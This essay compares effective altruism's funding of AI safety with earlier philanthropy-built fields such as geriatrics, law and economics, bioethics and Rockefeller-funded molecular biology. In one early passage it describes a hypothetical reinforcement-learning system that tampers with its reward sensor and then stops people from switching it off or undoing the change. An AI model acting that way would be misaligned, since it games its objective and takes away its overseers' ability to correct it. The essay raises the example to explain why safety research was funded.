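# Effective altruism's creation of AI safety compared with earlier fields built by philanthropy

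## What a patron-built field is, and how AI safety became one

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of the money for its early growth came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The most important donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. During the twentieth century, foundations similarly paid for much of the early growth of molecular biology, bioethics, law and economics, and geriatrics. The later history of those fields is some of the best evidence on what may become of AI safety.

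### Where fields come from

A field is a group of researchers who share questions, methods, places to publish and ways to train newcomers. It becomes a discipline when it has its own university departments, degrees and permanent posts. A patron is a funder that aims to create or expand a field, not only to buy particular results. A foundation that pays for doctoral students and a journal, in the hope that somebody will later ask better questions, is a patron, whereas a drug company that pays a laboratory to test a compound is a customer. Field-building is a patron's spending on people, training, meetings and institutions.

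*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser's 2017 survey for Open Philanthropy, found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres, calls for proposals) and that these often worked. Patrons differ less in their methods than in who draws up the plan. Active funders design it themselves and look for people to carry it out, while passive funders choose among plans that others bring to them. The John M. Olin Foundation was first a passive funder and then an active one. It learned of law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, from Henry Manne, a law professor who was raising money for the field. Later it became by far the field's largest funder and coordinated its spending with other foundations.

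American geriatrics is one of the purest cases of patronage on record. By the early 1980s doctors who specialised in old age had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but there were few of these doctors relative to the number of people who would soon be old. The John A. Hartford Foundation stopped funding nearly everything else and paid for geriatric centres, doctoral candidates, new curricula and training for future trainers. It also worked to get geriatric questions into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. This is a judgement about counterfactual credit, which is the part of a field's growth that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the patron.

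American environmentalism, more a movement than a research field, grew through many small gifts. The Sierra Club went from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985, and major philanthropists seem to have helped with only a negligible share of the roughly 12,000 local events that made up the first Earth Day in 1970. Environmentalism differed from geriatrics in degree, since foundations gave seed money to virtually every environmental organisation founded in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the largest organisations got most of their support from individuals and small donors, so no single donor could have ended the movement by losing interest.

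Other fields grow inside universities, where existing professors take up a subject and train students in it. Machine learning is the example closest to AI safety. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's May 2016 case for Open Philanthropy to enter the area, described a substantial field with a significant academic presence and significant corporate money, most of it directed at something other than the risks. In practice, the two kinds of origin mix. Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and appears to have grown within the university, but a foundation, the Volker Fund, paid to bring one of the field's founders, Aaron Director, to Chicago.

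### What AI safety studies

Daniel Dewey ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme in its first years. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he distinguished misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors will react to the rise of such systems. Technical researchers work mostly on misalignment, and their effort to make advanced systems act as people intend is called alignment.

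Karnofsky gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A system that plays an Atari game gets its reward from the score, so it learns to play well. A far more capable system, free to act outside the game, might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, fix the reading at its maximum and then stop anyone from switching it off or undoing the change. This would formally solve the problem the designers posed, but presumably not in the way they wanted. The behaviour might appear only once the system was sophisticated and had plenty of real-world data, so testers of an earlier version would see nothing wrong.

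On the strategic side, researchers ask how governments and companies should act as such systems come closer to being built, and how to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it. Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to do this work, but he was wary of paying people to publicise the dangers. He thought regulating AI as it existed in 2016 would probably do more harm than good.

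### How the money arrived

The first institutes were very small. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its original purpose was to speed up AI, and it turned to the dangers only around 2005. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million for research concerned with the future. A small part of the gift paid for a few people to work for three years at what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the staff worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. They moved towards AI in the early 2010s, and Bostrom's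 book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), became a bestseller.

MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014 and FHI had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013, according to Coefficient Giving's 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The other organisations it listed, at Cambridge, Stanford and Boston, were too new to have figures. MIRI and FHI, with a little over $2 million a year between them, made up most of the field.

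The Boston body was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer group. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk attended and gave $10 million for research grants, which the Cambridge centre announced on 15 January (CSER 2015). FLI planned to spend $6 million of this on a first round, and nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority cause in March. Its staff read the first-round applications with an outside adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that good proposals would fail for lack of money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015) credits the total to Musk and Open Philanthropy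 together. Musk's share was about five-sixths.

Open Philanthropy topped up the round for a patron's reasons. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, published *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which describes the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Staff thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, which would ordinarily count against a grant. They did not consider this a major concern, because they also wanted to keep talented applicants from becoming demoralised and giving up on the subject.

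Effective altruists came to AI risk by the same reasoning that had led them to cheap health measures. They ask where an extra dollar does the most good, and they are willing to act on a small chance when the stakes are very large. Health measures of this kind have received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Open Philanthropy scored causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought it likely enough to matter given the harm it would do. On neglectedness, he knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had by then turned most of his attention to OpenAI.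 Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt, but conversations about open technical problems had eased it. Most of the few organisations already working on the risk also had ties to effective altruism, so its donors heard the arguments early and from people they knew. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

Open Philanthropy then gave the cause more senior staff time than any of its other focus areas that year. On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 to launch it at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy gave the prospect of "establishing AI safety research as a field" as one reason for the grant. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. FHI and MIRI had both started with money from other funders, but Open Philanthropy became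 FHI's biggest donor, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, against less than $900,000 from the next funder on EA Forum's list.

Company and government money came later. In 2016 Karnofsky found government funders interested but heavily constrained. By February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, which had taken philanthropic money in the name of safety nine years earlier, contributed £5.6 million. The company said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment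 research fund*. This assurance comes from the donor, though the institute does select the projects.

Philanthropists still actively fund AI safety, as they did before. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. But philanthropic money has become harder to distinguish from company money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of donations to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts employees of those companies among the field's funders and notes that Anthropic has since gone public.

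### Five dimensions and four outcomes

AI safety can be compared with four earlier fields that foundations funded. The Rockefeller Foundation, under its natural-sciences director Warren Weaver, funded molecular biology from the 1930s into the 1950s. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations funded bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, alongside some federal money. The Olin Foundation began funding law and economics at elite law schools in the early 1980s and was the field's leading philanthropic funder for more than a decade. The Hartford Foundation began funding geriatrics at about the same time and was still known for it thirty years later.

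These fields differ from one another and from AI safety in five ways. One is speed, which covers how fast a field adds people and money and whether it can train and judge newcomers at the same rate. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of its founding in 1971, so fast growth is not unique to AI safety.

A field depends more on a few funders when the largest donor provides a larger share of its money and when grantees would find that money harder to replace, as Sam Bankman-Fried's grantees found when his crypto exchange FTX failed in 2022. But a field can depend on one foundation's money without sharing its outlook. The Olin Foundation, which funded law and economics, was conservative, while many of the field's practitioners leaned left or simply wanted to make law more empirical.

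Reliance on outsiders concerns where a field's founders come from and how established neighbouring disciplines receive them. Theologians and philosophers built bioethics largely because American doctors had left medical ethics alone. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who hoped to build objects atom by atom, fared worse. They courted the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of chemists. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser suspects that the quarrel slowed the field's growth, but allows that doubts about feasibility may be the whole explanation.

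The last dimension, autonomy, is the ability of a field's researchers to set their own questions, judge their own work and contradict their funders without losing their livelihood. A field can be autonomous despite some steering, which is a patron's influence on the questions, methods or explanations the field adopts. Every patron who pays for one line of work and declines another steers a little. A field loses its autonomy when people lose their jobs for reaching unwelcome answers. The first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States came close to that position because they relied on local businessmen, who generally abandoned their declared free-market principles when state intervention favoured their own businesses.

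A patron-built field can be absorbed, captured, durable or collapsed. It is absorbed when its work continues inside older disciplines while its separate identity fades. It is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those who pay for it or those it studies. It is durable if it keeps its size and purpose after its first patron has gone. It collapses if it loses most of its people and output when its money or credibility goes. These terms describe fields, not single institutes. For example, AI safety continued after FHI closed in April 2024, following years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

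The outcomes can also combine, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests. In this technique, developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Jan Leike helped to create it after a period at FHI, and according to Ough it now underlies every major large language model. The work has been absorbed, in that engineers can use the technique without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. It would also be captured if companies decided which safety methods to develop next and preferred the ones that make a product easier to sell. A head count would not reveal this, because the number of people in the field could keep rising while its purpose changed.

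## Open Philanthropy's studies of past philanthropy and what they can prove

The people who later ran Open Philanthropy began studying earlier donors in 2012, three years before their first grant on AI. They were still at GiveWell and were starting to look beyond charities with proven programmes towards riskier giving. GiveWell found few useful sources. Most books on philanthropy were how-to guides, and most histories did not list cases in which a foundation had made a difference or failed to. The best source it found was a casebook published to accompany *The Foundation: A Great American Secret*, which describes 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation initiatives since 1900.

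Some of the 100 were very impressive, among them the crop research behind the Green Revolution and the development of the Pap smear. Foundations had also tried surprisingly often to change what universities taught, and the universities had often gone along, though the long-term value of those changes was mostly unclear. But the casebook included no failures or dissenting opinions, so a reader could not tell how many disappointments there were for each success, or whether anyone other than the casebook's authors considered it a success.

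In 2013 GiveWell considered spending up to roughly $250,000 that year on better histories of philanthropy. Its ideas included a list of 20 major successes from the previous 25 years, a list of 20 major failures, and long case studies of both. Each case study would cover what philanthropy had contributed, what else had mattered, who had opposed the change, and what good the change had done.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, began advising on the project early that year. He later wrote about health care for homeless people, the Affordable Care Act, the campaign for same-sex marriage and the founding of the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Suzanne Kahn studied another think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and its work on state tax credits. Paul Rubinson studied nuclear non-proliferation, and Tamara Mann Tweel wrote about drug-safety legislation and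 the falling price of HIV drugs. A grant to the Urban Institute, a research organisation, supported further work. Rubinson reviewed the literature on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Maoz Brown examined four cases of philanthropy and American student movements, and David Austin Walsh reviewed the scholarship on conservative giving in higher education.

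Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies that the organisation commissioned directly. Most are about a law, a policy campaign or a think tank, and none is about the growth of an academic field. The list also omits the 20 failures. Coefficient Giving now describes the historians' task as analysing "major philanthropic success stories".

### Muehlhauser's study of young fields

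Luke Muehlhauser studied academic fields himself, in the survey that supplied several of the cases already described. He announced it on 26 April 2017 in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). The survey covered eight cases: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He looked briefly at some others but left them out.

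Muehlhauser drew his candidates from the notes on the casebook, a bibliography by Soskis, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then chose cases mostly by how closely they resembled the field of AI risk, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good sources were available. Resemblance to AI risk mattered because AI was where the organisation was most likely to use the lessons soon.

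He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and cited his sources in full. He worked faster on the other seven fields and, to save time, mostly did not cite sources for particular claims. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and largely followed one book by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he thought might be the best of all the histories he had consulted. For the Hartford Foundation's spending on geriatrics, he relied mainly on a conversation with Norman Volk and took much of the detail from the foundation's own annual report. For animal advocacy, he relied heavily on a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

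He found that the obvious methods often work, but also that fields differ enormously in who pays, whether the funders are active or passive, and how much of the growth comes from deliberate effort rather than events that nobody in the field controls. These differences limit the use of the first finding, since a method's success in one field is only modest evidence about a field with different funders in a different decade.

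Muehlhauser said his account of bioethics could be substantially mistaken and that the quicker studies were even more likely to contain errors. He offered only a rough impression of why cryonics and nanotechnology had stayed small, and did not know whether the mistakes he had identified made much difference.

### What reached the AI grants

The clearest early link between this research and AI safety is in Karnofsky's May 2016 case for the cause. He listed, among work already under way, a search for past examples of philanthropists helping technical fields to grow. He also claimed "ample precedent" for giving slow, steady support to people and institutions before anyone could say exactly what they would achieve. But in the same post he already planned to fund academic centres, workshops, calls for proposals and fellowships. Muehlhauser endorsed a similar list of methods eleven months later,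 so his published study came too late to have suggested the plan. Early findings may have reached Karnofsky in conversation, since Muehlhauser had spoken to Volk on 1 April 2016.

Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy courted mainstream AI researchers because he feared that if funders pushed lines of research without the support of leading researchers, the whole subject would be taken less seriously. By the time of the post, his team had asked for 35 conversations with researchers it did not already know well and had held 25. It made a particular effort to find sceptics, although a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. He did not cite nanotechnology, whose advocates chemists had shut out, or any other historical case. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), a long interview with him, did cover both the history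 of philanthropy and the danger of hype getting ahead of the science in a new field. Muehlhauser thought hype was one of the things that had hurt nanotechnology, so it is plausible that the case had some influence on Karnofsky by then.

Open Philanthropy's ideas about active funding have a different origin. Karnofsky (2013), in *Challenges of Passive Funding*, drew them mainly from talks with other large funders, especially the Gates Foundation, which had helped create many of the organisations it supported. His instinct was to be as passive as possible, because people working in a field usually know it better than a funder does. He found this impractical because charities seldom write a detailed proposal until they know that a particular funder is interested. One of his examples was Dario Amodei, then an academic scientist. GiveWell had expressed interest in improving how science works,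 without promising money, and this had spurred Amodei to develop a strategy for a new group of scientists with that aim.

By 2017 the AI programme was quite active, and Dewey described a "personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants, in which his staff had long discussions with the professors and students they might fund. He said this was necessary because the problems that interested Open Philanthropy were unusual and hard to convey in writing. His argument for field-building did not cite earlier philanthropists either. He thought the world would handle transformative AI better if experts had already spent years working on the problem and criticising one another's work. A funder can also measure a field's growth, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future of civilisation. He called the first workshop for grantees an experiment, and expected to work out the planned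 fellowship for doctoral students by trial and error.

That fellowship began in May 2018. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), more than 180 people applied and seven machine-learning researchers won support, at a cost of about $1,245,000 over five years. That year Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two researchers, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety. Both schemes resemble what foundations had done in other fields, but this is weak evidence that those earlier efforts influenced Open Philanthropy, because almost any funder of young scientists would think of fellowships first.

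The most explicit acknowledgement that past philanthropy influenced the AI grants came in 2020 and concerned policy. Muehlhauser began Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* by describing two foundations that had funded work leading to an American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. He wrote that such stories "help inspire and inform" the AI grants. In a footnote, he added that the case showed only that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and that he was not suggesting that AI was like loose warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent.

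In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explained the early grants as a response to uncertainty. There were few obvious ways to improve the outcome, so the organisation funded research, institutions and training, and let grantees disagree about the dangers. Berger and Oehlsen mentioned no precedent from the history of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving still says that the historical research informs its approach, but only in general terms. None of these documents identifies an AI safety grant that the case studies caused, enlarged or stopped. The history seems to have made Open Philanthropy more willing to take long, uncertain bets, but there is little sign that it determined which ones.

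### From precedent to prediction

Precedents could still be good evidence about AI safety even if they had little effect on the people funding it. An argument from them would need something like these premises:

1. In several young fields, patrons paid for fellowships, centres, meetings and the like, and the fields grew.
2. The spending caused a good part of the growth.
3. The cases are a fair sample of what happens when patrons try this.
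4. AI safety is like those fields in the respects that decided whether they grew.
5. A bigger field does what its patron wanted.

The histories support the first premise well enough. Most of the difficulty over causation lies in judging how much would have happened without the funder, and one of Kahn's cases shows why this is so hard. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study* summarises her account of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that works on tax and spending for people on low incomes. Judged by who did what, the Field Foundation created the think tank. Two men at the foundation, Dick Boone and Robert Stein, had the idea and asked Bob Greenstein to run it, without considering anyone else. The foundation gave $175,000 in the first year and $150,000 in the second.

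But the Field Foundation's counterfactual credit depends on what would have happened without its grants. Suppose, to invent some numbers, there was a 50% chance that another funder would have started an equally good think tank four years later, and a 50% chance that nobody ever would. The foundation's expected credit over the first 20 years is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 years of the think tank's work. If the chance of another funder stepping in four years later was 90%, the credit falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 years. The grants, letters and people would be the same in both cases, so a historian choosing between the two figures would need to know what other foundations were considering at the time, and even those foundations may not have known.

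Credit also can't be divided among contributors the way costs can. If the think tank needed both Greenstein and the foundation to start, each gets full counterfactual credit, and the shares add up to 200%. A complete account would also subtract what Greenstein would have done otherwise and what the money would have funded instead. The same problem affects Muehlhauser's judgement, after reading the histories, that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders. He added that it was hard to know for sure.

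Soskis ran into this problem with the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance reform. He started with one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which had paid for a leading advocacy group, and then traced the funding back through decades of research and earlier campaigns. *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* reports that nearly everyone he interviewed was fairly certain that philanthropy had helped, but found it much harder to say how or to connect the help with any particular grant. The more a law matters, the more groups work on it, and the harder it is for any one of them to claim the result, which Soskis calls an evaluative paradox. He also found that much of the literature favours those who made the final push over those who prepared the way.

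A similar paradox probably applies to research fields. AI safety's first funders have a fairly clear claim to credit for the field's early years, when two small institutes made up most of it. Their claim to credit for its present size is much less clear, because companies and governments now also pay for the work.

Outside events make it even harder to tell how much philanthropy contributed. Neoliberal economists spent decades developing their ideas with help from sympathetic donors. Their success is usually credited to this patience, but they also benefited from the stagflation of the 1970s, which discredited the prevailing economics, and from business owners who stood to gain from neoliberal policies and promoted them aggressively. Muehlhauser thought that support from big business might be the biggest single reason for the movement's success. Environmentalists owe one of their best legal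 tools partly to luck. In 1969, Congress passed a law with a vague requirement for environmental impact statements. The main environmental groups had done almost nothing to bring this about and at first barely noticed it, but they later found that they could sue under the law, and the courts read it broadly.

Developments in AI have given AI safety outside help of this kind. Berger and Oehlsen list several reasons why concern has spread, including rapid technical progress and new evidence of misbehaviour by AI systems, and note that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have all turned towards safety. But Open Philanthropy had given large grants to Russell's centre by 2016 and to Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal by 2017, and it is unclear how much those grants, rather than events, influenced what the two men did later.

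The sample also suffers from selection bias. Suppose foundations had tried to build 100 fields with fellowships, centres and conferences, and ten had flourished. A book about those ten would show the same methods in every chapter, and its readers would never learn that the methods had failed nine times out of ten. The casebook has this bias almost by definition. Muehlhauser's study has less of it, because he looked for similarity to AI risk and included two fields that stayed small even though philanthropists largely kept them going. Yet he took some of his candidates from the casebook, and his preference for well-documented cases had a similar effect, because historians are unlikely to write about a field that dies in its third year.

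Eight cases are also very few for the variety he found. He named four main sources of money (large philanthropists, small donors, governments and companies). Combining these with active or passive funders, and with growth mostly from within or mostly from outside, gives 16 kinds of field, so eight cases could cover at most half of them, with one case each. The cases also overlap, since neoliberal scholars helped to found law and economics, the great early success of the conservative legal movement.

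Muehlhauser did about as much as anyone could have in 2016 to find cases similar to AI safety, which was then a small field with few opponents. Berger and Oehlsen have since described several companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars that are trying to build AI as generally capable as people are, and a well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts. A case chosen because it resembled the earlier field may be a poor guide to the present one.

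Philanthropy has also changed. Of the casebook's 100 initiatives, GiveWell judged 14 the most impressive. These included nine of the 22 initiatives from before 1950 (roughly 41%), but only five of the 78 later ones (6%). The earlier projects have had longer to prove themselves, but it may also be that more people are now trying to do good, leaving fewer openings for each. Open Philanthropy made a similar point about the think tank in its summary of Kahn's study, where it doubted that grants as small as the Field Foundation's could achieve as much today, even after adjusting for inflation.

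A field can grow and still disappoint its funders or do harm. Muehlhauser noted that people still argue about whether the rise of bioethics was good for medicine. In his 2020 account of the governance grants, he used an example to show why this matters to a funder. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 40 units. If the chance of producing nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and each expected unit of benefit costs twice as much. He encountered doubt about whether a grant might do harm more often in AI governance than in technical alignment, and histories of how quickly fields grew do little to resolve it.

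### Learning from failures

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that precedents are useful as warnings. One well-documented example may be enough to warn that a new field can make enemies of its neighbours, even though claiming that fellowships usually build fields requires knowing how often they fail. One example is especially likely to be enough when the precaution takes little effort. Being polite about mainstream machine learning is easy for an AI safety researcher, so it may be worthwhile even if rudeness was not what held nanotechnology back.

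Other precautions carry more risk. A funder who took the nanotechnologists' early publicity as a warning might tell AI safety researchers to stay out of the newspapers. If the danger from AI is close, that silence could be very harmful, and Muehlhauser's evidence about nanotechnology is too weak to justify the risk.

The casebook contains a less familiar warning, that institutions can outlive their purpose. When the National Merit Scholarship Corporation began in 1955, 38% of the most able American students were not going on to college, and its awards may have changed many lives. By 2012, GiveWell had the impression that a $2,500 award was small compared with tuition and partly replaced other aid, so it no longer seemed to affect who could attend. This example comes from a collection of successes, and the 20 case studies of failures that GiveWell once considered commissioning would probably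 have provided more like it.

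## The Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biology programme

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding it in 1933, five years before it had a name, and kept unusually full records. Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, used them to reconstruct what the foundation's officers planned, what its trustees cut and how the grants took shape, including the false starts and abandoned plans.

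### From buildings to research

Through most of the 1920s several Rockefeller boards gave money to universities, but very little of it paid for research directly. Their officers feared seeming to use Rockefeller's wealth to tell scientists what to study, so they gave the strongest universities large sums for buildings and endowment and let them decide how to spend the money. To support individuals, they paid for fellowships and let committees of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, choose the fellows. One board, the International Education Board, gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929 and earmarked only 1.6% of it for research. Its largest gifts included $6 million for a telescope and $2 million for a biology building at Harvard.

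By the mid-1920s, capital grants no longer bought much influence over academic science as a whole, because student numbers, alumni gifts and the cost of science kept rising while the Rockefeller endowment stayed the same. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, brought most of the boards' work together in one foundation with five divisions, one of them for the natural sciences. The reorganised foundation would concentrate on "the advancement of knowledge", which in practice meant research in universities, so its officers now had to judge research themselves.

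For a few years the natural sciences division carried on much as before. Between 1929 and 1932 it put 67% of its $11.9 million into capital. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, directed the division briefly before becoming the foundation's president. In September 1930 he recruited Herman Spoehr as director, a plant physiologist who wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Spoehr resigned the following August. If he had stayed, molecular biology might have needed another patron, and Kohler attributes the choice of field largely to historical contingency.

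Mason then approached Warren Weaver, who chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin. Mason had taught Weaver there and had written a physics textbook with him. Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology (Rees 1987, *Warren Weaver*). He also insisted that he was the wrong man to run a biology programme because he had no training in the subject. They hired him anyway, and he became director in January 1932. Weaver later wrote that he could teach, organise and absorb information, but that he lacked the "creative spark that makes a good researcher". He had also misjudged his own subject, expecting the new quantum mechanics to come to nothing.

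### A plan with several names

Weaver thought physicists and chemists had developed instruments and methods that could answer basic questions about life, such as how cells use energy and what genes are made of. He wanted to pay people to apply them.

Weaver set out his reasoning in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*. Physical scientists first learned to solve problems with two variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. Later they learned to handle problems with billions of variables, where individual events are unpredictable but averages are not. A life insurer, for example, can predict how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Living things fall in between, with perhaps dozens of important variables that all affect one another, so a biologist cannot learn how a heart works by taking it out of the animal. Weaver called these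 problems of "organized complexity", and thought that biologists could make progress on them only with much finer ways of separating substances and seeing their structure. He developed this argument in the 1940s, so it may be tidier than his thinking in 1932.

Geneticists and embryologists were already predicting that chemistry would transform their subjects, so the basic idea was not new. Biologists also knew from experience how hard this kind of research was. Weaver's advantages were money and an outsider's habit of thinking about problems rather than disciplines. His division had roughly $2 million a year, a large share of all the money available for research in the United States in 1932.

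Weaver's first detailed proposal, in the autumn of 1932, was much broader than the programme that followed. It covered the earth and atmosphere, genetics, quantitative psychology, the structure of matter and the theory of probability, as well as the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes". Mason struck out psychology and most of the physical science. The trustees ended the earth science in 1934, which left vital processes, including genetics. Kohler thinks these cuts helped Weaver by removing interests that would probably have distracted him.

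At first Weaver worked closely with Alan Gregg, who ran the medical sciences division and wanted to make psychiatry more scientific. They presented their programmes to the trustees together as "psychobiology". In the depths of the Depression, some people blamed science for unemployment and called for a halt to research. One trustee wanted to put much of the foundation's money into the study of crime. Weaver responded with large promises. In February 1934 he asked the trustees whether science could bring sex under rational control, cure glandular disease "before it is too late" and breed "superior men". The alliance with Gregg also let him defend basic biochemistry as groundwork for medicine.

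Weaver changed the programme's name from "vital processes" to "experimental biology" at the trustees' urging. Their review in late 1934 left most of the programme intact. Fosdick became president of the foundation in 1936, and the next year he moved hormones, nutrition and the biology of sex to Gregg's division. This suited Weaver, who used the change to press for more organic and physical chemistry. The natural science section of the 1938 annual report began with 16 pages headed "Molecular Biology", which according to Rees was probably the first use of the term.

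### The project grant

Weaver had meant to offer fellowships to train young scientists and small grants-in-aid, of $100 to $1,000, to help former fellows in their first jobs. He had hoped to rely mainly on block grants, which committees at each university would divide among their own researchers.

The Depression made block grants impossible. The foundation's investments yielded 4.21% of their book value in 1933, down from 6.59% in 1929, and commitments from the 1920s were falling due. The foundation suspended both block grants and scattered grants-in-aid, so Weaver had to fall back on an intermediate kind of grant, which he had thought of as a provisional compromise.

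A project grant paid a scientist, or a group from different departments, for a planned piece of research, usually one that applied a physical technique to a biological problem. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, or roughly $20,000 in all. The foundation could have made about 100 of them for the price of Harvard's biology building. The size of the grants satisfied both the trustees who disliked scattering money and those who feared extravagance. Universities paid the overheads. The grants let physicists and biologists work together without waiting for their departments to merge or hire anyone.

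Project grants also shifted decisions from the universities to the foundation. Under a block grant a university committee chose the research, and Weaver might never hear of the alternatives. With project grants, he and his staff first decided which fields mattered and then looked for the leading people in them. They sought out researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Weaver could often influence a proposal discreetly before it went to the trustees. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects:

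| Area | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

American researchers ran 31 of the projects. Six of the eight in Europe were in biochemistry, where Weaver thought the United States badly lacked good organic chemists.

In 1934, Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received a grant to study heavy water, in which a heavier form, or isotope, of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. An animal's body treats the two forms almost alike, but chemists can tell them apart, so researchers can label a substance with heavy hydrogen and trace it through the body. Kohler considers the later work on isotopes in biochemistry by Hans Clarke, Rudolf Schoenheimer and others particularly successful. In Copenhagen, the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George von Hevesy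 and the physiologist August Krogh received a grant to use radioactive isotopes, which researchers can trace by their radiation.

The foundation also helped The Svedberg, a Swedish chemist, develop his ultracentrifuge for biochemical work. An ultracentrifuge spins a liquid at up to 1,000 turns a second to separate particles of different density. Weaver recalled that in 1936 the world had only two high-speed analytical models, one at Svedberg's laboratory in Uppsala and the other at the Lister Institute in London. The foundation then paid the University of Wisconsin to build another. A year later it helped Jesse Beams, at the University of Virginia, replace Svedberg's turbine with an electrical drive. By 1958 the ultracentrifuge was standard laboratory equipment.

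Instruments were a fairly safe purchase for a patron in Weaver's position. If the first project produced nothing interesting, other researchers could still use the machine or copy it.

### The manager of science

Kohler calls Weaver a "manager of science", by which he means someone who sets policy for research on a national scale and oversees it without supervising experiments. Weaver, who ran no laboratory, surveyed much of biology and chemistry, decided which areas were weak or promising, thought up research that might help, and found scientists to do it. In Britain, Walter Fletcher did similar work at the Medical Research Council, a government body, whereas Weaver had a private endowment and answered to a board of trustees.

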